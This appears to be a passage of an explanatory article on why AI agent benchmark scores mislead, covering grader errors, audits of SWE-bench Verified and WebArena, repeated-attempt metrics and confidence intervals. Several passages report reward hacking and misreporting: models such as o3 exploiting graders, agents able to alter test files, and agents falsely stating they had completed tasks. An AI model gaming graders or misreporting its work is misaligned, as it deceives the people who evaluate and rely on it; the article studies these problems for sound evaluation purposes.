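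A human success rate is also less useful for comparison if people and agents worked under different conditions. The 68 per cent human rate in METR's maintainer reviews comes from changes that had already been reviewed once, and often corrected, while the agents submitted first drafts. Human first drafts would probably have scored lower. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same instructions, the same number of attempts and the same chance to respond to comments, without telling reviewers whether a person or an agent wrote each change.

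## When the grader is wrong

Even when the standard of success is clear, a grader can fail an agent that did the task or pass one that didn't. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions a sound test must meet. Task validity means that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

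Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that one task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, lacks task validity. It concerns the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual computer has no battery, so no agent can pass. They also found a lapse in outcome validity on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. The grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book.

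A false pass is a pass for work that didn't do the task, and a false fail is a fail for work that did. Together they determine how far a published score is from the truth:

observed rate = true rate × share of good work passed + (1 − true rate) × share of bad work passed

A perfect grader passes all the good work and none of the bad, which makes the two rates equal.

### How errors change a score

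The airline section of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, gives an example of an error that flatters an agent. In 38 per cent of its tasks the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the booking records are unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned only empty responses. It left the records unchanged as well, so it passed all of these tasks. Its true rate was zero, and the grader passed 38 per cent of its bad work:

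0 × share of good work passed + 1 × 0.38 = 38 per cent

An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35 per cent on the same test, less than the agent that did nothing. That score is hard to interpret because it combines passes on possible and impossible requests. GPT-4o could have fulfilled anywhere from none of the possible requests, if all its passes came from impossible ones, to 56 per cent of them (35 out of every 62), if all its passes came from possible ones.

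Errors can also harm an agent. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks and had people review the attempts that the grader failed. In the best of four set-ups, the grader had passed 51 tasks. The reviewers found 12 more in which the agent had done what the user asked, for a total of 63. The true rate was therefore 38.2 per cent, and the grader had passed 81 per cent of the good work:

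0.382 × 0.81 + 0.618 × 0 = 30.9 per cent

The failure rate drops from 69 to 62 per cent after the correction, assuming there were no false passes. The reviewers didn't look for any.

Grading errors had also created a misleading pattern in these results. With a memory aid, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks when allowed 15 actions but only 43 when allowed 25, which suggested that the extra actions had hurt its performance. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57.

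A grader that makes mistakes at the same rates for every agent still distorts measured success rates. The table shows the effect of a grader that passes 90 per cent of good work and 10 per cent of bad work.

| True success rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% |

The weak agent's score rises by nine points and the strong agent's falls by nine. An agent that did every task correctly would score about 90 per cent, and readers might blame the model for the missing tenth.

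### How each kind of grader errs

**Text matching** compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the match must be exact, correct answers can fail because of extra words. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails because the grader accepts only the park's name. Zhu and colleagues would count a wrong format as a genuine failure if the instructions specified the format, which seems fair. But *WebChoreArena* (2025) notes that some WebArena tasks require an exact match without clearly telling the agent to return only the answer.

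A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the right text, so it can pass an agent that failed the task. On 2 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent could pass by pasting the whole database into its reply.

**Software tests** run the agent's code and check what it does. They pass bad code if they miss the cases where it breaks. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, tests each program on random numbers but never varies the size or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Tests can also fail good code, especially when programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl, argue in *Position* (2026) that such tests penalise equally valid designs. They prefer tests that check the required behaviour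 and leave the design to the agent.

**Checks of the final state** inspect the files, database records or web pages that the agent leaves behind. They work well when the result is a few fields in a database. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows in the ServiceNow software, Dong and colleagues re-examined 24 recorded failures and found that all had been graded correctly. These checks work badly when the test environment changes. In OSWorld's Chrome browser section, 13 of 46 tasks broke because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions, and the checks still looked for the old page elements. According to Zhu and colleagues, this understated the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section.

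**AI judges** read a record of the attempt, sometimes with screenshots, and decide whether the agent succeeded. Lù and colleagues compared 12 of them with human experts on 1,302 attempts from five web benchmarks. The judges mostly erred by passing failed attempts, and none was right about more than 70 per cent of the attempts it passed. The benchmarks' own rules, mostly text matching and state checks, were right about 83.8 per cent of the attempts they passed, but mostly erred by failing successful ones. They passed only 55.9 per cent of the attempts that experts considered successful, compared with 83.1 per cent for the judge whose passes were most often right, which was based on GPT-4o.

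The table shows the success rates that the three kinds of grader gave to the same attempts on WebArena.

| Agent's model | Human experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o's failure rate is 50, 58 or 74 per cent, depending on the grader. Grading errors also change the ranking. Experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic graders put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The GPT-4o judge did not noticeably favour GPT-4o here, overrating it by 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL by 19.

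Lù and colleagues found that the judges too often accepted an agent's own account of its work. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the judge passed an agent that had repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded.

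A judge can also produce a nearly correct success rate from many wrong verdicts. On WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena, the GPT-4o judge gave Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 14.9 per cent, close to the experts' 13.8 per cent, but across all the agents on that benchmark, experts agreed with only 63 per cent of the judge's passes. False passes and false fails had largely cancelled out. Such a judge may be good enough for estimating a success rate, but not for finding out which tasks an agent can do.

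These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones appear to do better. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones, an AI judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7 per cent of individual criteria across 100 attempts. The AI judge in ClawBench gave success rates within about two percentage points of those from human reviewers. Still, agreeing on single criteria is easier than agreeing on a full pass. If a task had ten criteria and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would get all ten right only 64 per cent of the time (0.957¹⁰). The share of correct final verdicts would be higher, because a mistake on one criterion doesn't change the verdict when the attempt fails on another.

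**Human experts** are the usual reference for other graders, but they disagree too. When a second expert reviewed GPT-4o's WebArena attempts, the two gave the same verdict 89.3 per cent of the time. If both were equally accurate, with accuracy a, and made independent errors, they would agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.893

which gives an accuracy of about 94 per cent each. Even a flawless AI judge would then appear to be wrong about 6 per cent of the time when compared with one expert. Experts are also slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use them only to check a sample.

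Raw agreement can look impressive for the wrong reason. If two graders each passed a random 10 per cent of attempts, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The phone benchmark's judge scored 0.89 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 reported no measure of this kind. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so that share isn't an estimate for the whole field.

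### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions about a test's tasks, grading and reporting. For example, a designer should confirm that no trivial change to the environment can earn a pass, and that agents can't see the answers. The team applied the list to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported their results.

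| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents could alter the test files | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| τ-bench, airline section | Doing nothing passes impossible requests | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| KernelBench | Tests vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
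| OSWorld, Chrome section | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for UI-TARS |

The table mixes two kinds of effect. The figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench are what an agent could score without doing the work, while those for KernelBench and OSWorld are errors in the results of real systems. A benchmark counts as flawed whether the error is one point or a hundred, so "seven out of ten" does not mean that 70 per cent of published scores are wrong. The team also chose popular benchmarks, which may be better or worse than the rest.

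WebArena shows that a benchmark can be too lenient and too strict at once. Zhu and colleagues found ways for an agent to gain up to 5.2 unearned points, such as sending empty replies. Lù and colleagues found that the grading rules, which can penalize answers written in full sentences, lowered GPT-4o's score by 17 points.

Dong and colleagues looked for successes that graders had wrongly marked as failures. They took 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two AI models labeled all of them, and two groups of people labeled 104, including every case on which the models disagreed.

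| Benchmark | Failures re-examined | False fails by the grader | Broken tasks | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall share runs from 10.4 to 22.0 per cent, and the results for single benchmarks are much less certain. If the overall share applied to an agent with a recorded failure rate of 70 per cent, about 11 of those 70 points would be caused by the test, and the rest would be real failures.

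The share of faulty tasks is higher among those that no agent can solve. *WebChoreArena* reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed. About 134 of them, or 58.5 per cent, had errors in the task or the grading. This is to be expected, because broken tasks stay unsolved as agents improve and solve more of the sound ones.

As agents improve, grading errors account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose a grader rejects correct work on a fifth of a benchmark's tasks. An agent that can do half the tasks would have a measured failure rate of 60 per cent, and one in six of those failures would be false. If the agent could do 95 per cent of the tasks, its measured failure rate would fall to 24 per cent, but about four in five of the failures would be false.

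Publishers can repair such benchmarks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes and uses WebArena-Verified, a later release of WebArena with audited tasks, corrected reference answers and graders that always give the same verdict on the same work. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original.

Checking the grader doesn't remove every source of error. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which success rates on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. Caban argues, as a rule of thumb, that losses of validity multiply, so a test that keeps 70 per cent of its validity in the tasks, 80 per cent in the simulated people and 75 per cent in the grading keeps only 42 per cent overall. The rule is a useful warning, but readers can't use it to correct a particular score,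 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix errors in the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 programming tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. Scores on the benchmark became standard in announcements of new models. Later audits found that its tests rejected some correct solutions and accepted some incorrect ones.

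In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for false passes. One task involved a curve-fitting function that had to handle missing values in either of two columns. The original test covered only rows missing both values. A program from IBM passed it but crashed when only one value was missing.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write extra tests, and ran them on the agents' solutions and the human programmer's. Where the two behaved differently, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing solutions to those 26 tasks, and 92 were wrong. The researchers also repaired the software that reads the test results, which had misread the names of some tests. This exposed 79 wrong solutions. Together, the extra tests and the repair exposed 169 distinct wrong solutions.

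After the corrections, 11 of the 45 entries on the leaderboard (24.4 per cent) changed rank. On SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 tasks, 18 of 44 entries (40.9 per cent) did. Other accounts vary, and Zhu and colleagues write that 24 per cent of the top 50 positions were incorrect.

The scores hardly changed. The 169 wrong solutions average fewer than four per entry, or about 0.75 percentage points. The leader, an agent from Amazon, lost seven passes and fell from 55.0 to 53.6 per cent, which put it level with devlo, an agent that lost three. Rankings changed because the entries were close together. The true number of false passes is probably higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent had passed, and GPT-4o will have missed some cases.

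*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an OpenAI audit that looked mainly for false fails. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the task had not mentioned. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three faults.

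The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, which are the most likely to be broken. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months earlier. Broken tasks could therefore explain much of the apparent limit on the models' performance.

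Yet some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. One task's tests required a setting name that the task never gave, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the name from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks, which means they had been trained on those tasks.

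This is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score. Faulty tests lower a score and remembered solutions raise it, so 80.9 per cent could be too low or too high as a measure of programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI has an interest in how its own models score, but Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

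The flaws also affect studies that build on the benchmark. When METR compared test results with maintainers' decisions, it assumed that maintainers would never have merged a change that failed the automatic tests. OpenAI's audit makes that doubtful, so METR's acceptance rates for agents may be somewhat too low.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1 per cent to be broken. OpenAI estimates the share at about 30 per cent. The best models still passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so by that estimate they passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to reject incomplete work. In others, a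 model can pass if it happens to choose the detail that the tests require.

Datacurve, which publishes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, reached a similar conclusion by counting attempts instead of tasks. According to VentureBeat, it found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders were wrong on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve had a reason to look for faults in a competing benchmark, but OpenAI had less to gain from criticising a test it had just recommended.

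### High scores with no task solved

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could score about 98 to 100 per cent on seven of eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored 73 per cent on the eighth, OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

The program's true success rate was zero, so its score on each test is the share of its bad work that the grader passed. On seven of these tests, a near-perfect score therefore isn't enough by itself to show that an agent did anything useful, and someone has to look at the attempts.

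This doesn't mean the published scores on these benchmarks are false. The Berkeley team designed its program to get points without doing the work. Most agents try to do the task, and graders make far fewer errors on their attempts. The corrections by Yu and colleagues lowered the leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.4 points. When the grading rules that Lù and colleagues examined passed an attempt, they were right five times out of six.

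The distinction holds only if agents don't exploit the grader, and some do. Buntz recounts that METR caught models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploiting graders in 2025. On certain tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, this happened in every attempt. Suspected cheating is also why the time horizon of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol is so uncertain.

### Correcting a score

Auditors tend to find the kind of error they look for. Yu and colleagues re-tested passes, so they could only lower scores. Gan and colleagues re-examined failures, so they could only raise them. To estimate the true rate, someone has to check a random sample of both:

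true rate = observed rate × share of passes that are right + (1 − observed rate) × share of fails that are wrong

A hypothetical agent passes 200 of 500 tasks, for a score of 40 per cent. Reviewers check 50 of its passes and find 5 wrongly graded, then check 50 of its failures and find 10 wrongly graded. The corrected estimate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48 per cent. Checking only the passes would have given 36 per cent, and checking only the failures 52 per cent.

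In the sample of 50 failures, 10 verdicts were wrong, so the share of wrong verdicts among all 300 failures could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. This uncertainty alone puts the true success rate between about 43 and 56 per cent.

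## Repeated attempts and statistical uncertainty

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even if the model, harness, environment and grader stay the same. A published rate therefore depends on how many attempts the agent had and how the publisher combined them. It also depends on chance, both in how the attempts went and in which tasks the test happened to include.

### Three ways of counting

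Researchers use three measures:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. This is the ordinary success rate.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts.
- **pass^k** is the share of tasks solved in all of k attempts.

Suppose an agent passes three of its five attempts at a task, so its pass@1 is 60 per cent. There are ten ways to pick two of the five attempts. Both attempts pass in three of these pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 30 per cent and pass@2 is 90 per cent. For n attempts with c passes, the formulas are

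pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Researchers then average the results over all tasks.

pass@k shows whether the agent can do the task at all. It suits work where success is easy to recognise, such as code with good tests, because the user can rerun the agent until something passes. It also suits judgements about danger, since an attacker who fails can usually try again. pass^k shows whether people can rely on the agent. It suits a refund desk, where each customer gets one attempt and nobody checks the result.

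More attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so neither figure means much without its k. The similar notation also causes mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives GPT-4o's scores on one test as 61 per cent for pass@1 and 25 per cent for pass@8, but pass@8 cannot be lower than pass@1. The 25 per cent figure is pass^8.

### Where GPT-6 Astra's failures fall

Koc and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 per cent of single attempts on ShellBench. In sets of three attempts at the same task under the same conditions, it passed at least once in 75.1 per cent of sets and all three times in 48.8 per cent. Its failure rate is therefore about 38 per cent for single attempts, 25 per cent if one pass in three counts as success, and 51 per cent if all three attempts must pass.

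If the agent had the same 62.5 per cent chance of passing every task and the attempts were independent, it would pass at least once in 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7 per cent of the sets of three attempts and every time in 0.625³ = 24.4 per cent. The table compares these figures with the actual results. The shares for exactly one and exactly two passes follow from the three published rates.

| Passes in three attempts | Expected with equal odds | GPT-6 Astra |
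|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

The failures are concentrated on particular tasks. About two-thirds of the failed attempts belong to sets of three in which the agent failed every time. If the agent were equally likely to pass every task, only about one in seven would. The same figures imply that another attempt at the same task under the same conditions succeeds about 86 per cent of the time after a pass and about 23 per cent after a failure, compared with the headline rate of 62.5 per cent.

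Repeated failure doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability, because a criterion stricter than the request, such as the dinner task's rule about naming sources, can fail good work every time. The grader can also create some of the variation between runs, because the AI judge assessed each run only once, as Koc points out. If the judge sometimes errs at random, some sets of identical results will appear mixed, and the agent's work would be more consistent than the table suggests.

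Counting only tasks solved on every attempt can change a ranking. Tencent's Hy4 passed 49.3 per cent of single attempts, compared with 47.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 passed every attempt in 29.4 per cent of sets of three attempts, compared with 27.9 per cent for Hy4.

### Reliability in other tests

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly for many different people. In its 115 retail tasks, the simulated customer's wording changed between attempts but the correct outcome stayed the same. GPT-4o passed 61.2 per cent of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of passing all eight attempts at a task, was under 25 per cent. The researchers read 40 failed attempts and attributed only four to the simulated customer's instructions.

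The fall from 61 to under 25 per cent became the standard illustration of unreliable agents. If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent. The actual figure was higher because GPT-4o nearly always succeeded on a sizeable group of tasks, though it was unreliable on many others.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found the same pattern in 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*). They ran three open models ten times each in every combination of two harnesses and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The table shows two of their results alongside the others, with the equal-odds prediction in brackets.

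| Agent and test | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench | 3 | 62.5% | 75.1% (94.7%) | 48.8% (24.4%) |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% (99.4%) | 49.1% (10.3%) |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% (87.9%) | 15.5% (0.5%) |
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 8 | 61.2% | – | Under 25% (2.0%) |

The total score also varied from run to run. Across the twelve set-ups, the best of ten runs beat the worst by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 22.3 per cent, but its runs ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent, and a publisher could have chosen any of them to report. That agent ran at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model repeat its output exactly, but small rounding differences in the computation still change the occasional word.

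A one-word difference in what a model writes can change whether it solves a task. In two runs of the same task, the model wrote the same text for 93 tokens. In one run, it then wrote that it would search for a piece of code, looked in a single file, and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source code, searched the whole folder, and solved the task.

Recent models also vary from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for five models. The models had 180 first-run passes in total, but in 68 of these cases the same model failed the task in at least one later run. Claude Fable 5.1 had 43 first-run passes and later failed 21 of those tasks at least once. In one office task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs from the same starting state scored between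 0 and 0.679 out of 1.

Even measures of consistency vary by chance. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 professional tasks, the results for 25 per cent of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail. When they repeated the exercise on 50 of those tasks, the results for 46 per cent changed.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents become more consistent as they become more capable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 191 tasks from two benchmarks. For each task they calculated

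consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that passed. Five passes or five failures score 1, four passes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Average scores were low for all models. An overall reliability measure, which also covers rephrased instructions and the agent's ability to predict its own failures, improved only slightly over the two years, while success rates rose much more. Small models were often as consistent as large ones.

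The ShellBench results support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.77 by this formula, and the average for all 94 pairs of model and harness is 0.70. The gap between their success rates, 62.5 and 42.9 per cent, is much larger. But the formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. Pass^k is more useful for someone deciding whether to use an agent, because it counts only consistent success.

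### Do errors compound?

A popular argument is that agents must fail at long tasks because small errors add up. tianpan.co's *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (2026) calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task 35.8 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Fortune (2025) reported a similar point from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who compared a 1 per cent error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest. With those numbers, the same formula gives a success rate of practically zero.

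*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the formula

success rate = (1 − e)^N

where e is the chance of an error at each step and N is the number of steps. The chance of an error must be the same at every step, errors must be independent, and the result must be correct only if every step is. The arithmetic is right, but agents often don't meet these conditions.

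The last condition fails whenever an agent notices a mistake and repairs it. A mistyped command produces an error message, and the agent types it again. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, the formula becomes

success rate = (1 − e × (1 − r))^N

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 20 steps, with 5% errors per step |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
| Four-fifths | 82% |
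| Nine-tenths | 90% |

Repairs take extra steps, which can introduce new errors, so these figures are slightly optimistic. Still, an agent with 95 per cent accuracy per step can have a failure rate of 64 per cent or 10 per cent, and the higher figure applies only if the agent never corrects itself.

How often agents do so depends on the feedback they get. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models that check their reasoning without outside information don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. Agents usually get outside information, such as test results and error messages, but they don't always use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, the agents had received evidence of the error before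 the failure. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it.

These results can't give a value for r, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and so missed every error that an agent repaired. But the results do cast doubt on the assumption that errors are equally likely at every step. Under that assumption, half of the failed runs in the 20-step example would contain their first error by step 8, 40 per cent of the way through. In the runs Wang and colleagues studied, the median error came 18 per cent of the way through, and errors were often bad decisions about how to approach the task.

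Errors aren't independent either. In the reasoning tests of *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error in 8.9 per cent of steps that followed an error and 3.1 per cent of steps that followed a correct one. For the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more runs free of errors. With these two rates, about 53 per cent of 20-step runs would be free of errors, compared with 51 per cent if the same number of errors fell independently. However, clustering makes it harder to recover from an error.

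On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only about 23 per cent of second attempts at tasks it had failed. Many of its failures therefore seem to come from something lasting about the task, such as a skill the agent lacks or a requirement it keeps overlooking. If random slips at a constant rate caused most failures, second attempts would often succeed, at least when tasks were of similar length.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, as METR's time horizons show, and compounding errors are probably part of the reason. The formula illustrates a real risk in long chains of work that nobody checks, especially if an early mistake can't be undone. But the 36 per cent figure rests on an assumed error rate and the assumption that no errors are repaired, so it isn't evidence of how often any real agent fails.

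### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark's score would change if its designers had drawn different tasks of the same kind. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. For n tasks with one attempt each and an observed success rate p, the usual approximation is

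p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 62.5 per cent on 100 tasks, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 100), or about 9.5 percentage points, giving an interval of 53 to 72 per cent. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks. For TheAgentCompany, where Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 53 of 175 tasks, the margin is 6.8 points. The "70 per cent" failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 63 to 76 per cent with another set of similar tasks.

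The approximation becomes unreliable when there are few tasks or the score is close to 0 or 100 per cent. In one of Sediqin and colleagues' results, only 2 of 18 passes by GPT-5.6 Sol were still counted as passes after further checks. The formula gives a range of −3 to 26 per cent, which includes impossible negative values. The researchers used the Wilson interval, which is better suited to small counts and gives 3 to 33 per cent.

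If an agent fails every task, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, has a tier of 38 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of p would fail all 38 with probability (1 − p)³⁸. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 7.6 per cent, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer. An agent that could do one such task in 15 would still score zero about 7 per cent of the time.

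These intervals account only for sampling error. They depend on the tasks being a random sample of the work in question, which is almost never true of agent benchmarks, and they leave out grading errors and the effect of the harness. The uncertainty about how an agent would do at other work is therefore larger.

### More runs or more tasks

Running each task several times reduces the luck in the attempts but not the luck in the choice of tasks. With T tasks and k attempts at each, the margin is

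1.96 × √((B + W ÷ k) ÷ T)

where B is the variance between tasks, which reflects how much their difficulty differs for the agent, and W is the variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only W, whereas more tasks shrink both. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues measured a B of 0.143 and a W of 0.040. The table shows the margins these values would give.

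| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±8.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±7.6 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±7.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±3.7 points |

Using 500 attempts to repeat the same 100 tasks barely narrows the margin, while spreading them over 500 tasks more than halves it. GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench results are similar, as the margin is about 9.5 points for one attempt at each of 100 tasks and 7.5 points for unlimited attempts at each. Treating its 4,500 attempts as separate tasks in the simple formula would give a margin of 1.4 points, far too small for a claim about everyday tasks in general.

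Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring pass^k, and they help show whether one agent beats another on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation on SWE-bench Verified, a researcher needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. A lead of 2 or 3 points from single runs may therefore be due to chance. Even a lead confirmed by 36 runs applies only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the agents might rank differently on others.

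The limits of repetition are clearest when an agent scores zero. Suppose an agent can always do 5 per cent of such tasks and never the rest. There is a 14 per cent chance that the 38 tasks include none it can do, in which case it would score zero however many times the researchers ran the test. Three attempts at each task would then produce 114 failures, and dividing 3 by 114 would wrongly suggest a true rate below 3 per cent.

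## Tests built to be hard or to make a point

Chance and the way the designers picked the tasks are both reasons to doubt a score of zero on 38 tasks. If the designers put tasks in a group because agents fail them, agents will do badly on that group, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the tasks resemble ordinary work.

A slant is a feature of a test's design that pushes its result in a predictable direction, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. A driving examiner who tests learners only on icy roads will fail more of them than one who tests in summer. Both failure rates are accurate, and the icy-road rate is useful to a mountain rescue service. It misleads only if someone reports it as the share of learners who can't drive.

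### Why designers pick hard tasks

Some designers want headroom, a gap between the best current score and a perfect one, so that a better agent can get a visibly better result. They judge difficulty by the work itself, for example by how long it takes an expert. Other designers run current models on a pool of candidate tasks and keep the ones the models get wrong. Still others start from a conclusion, such as that agents aren't ready for office work or that a new product is ready for it, and pick tasks that will support it.

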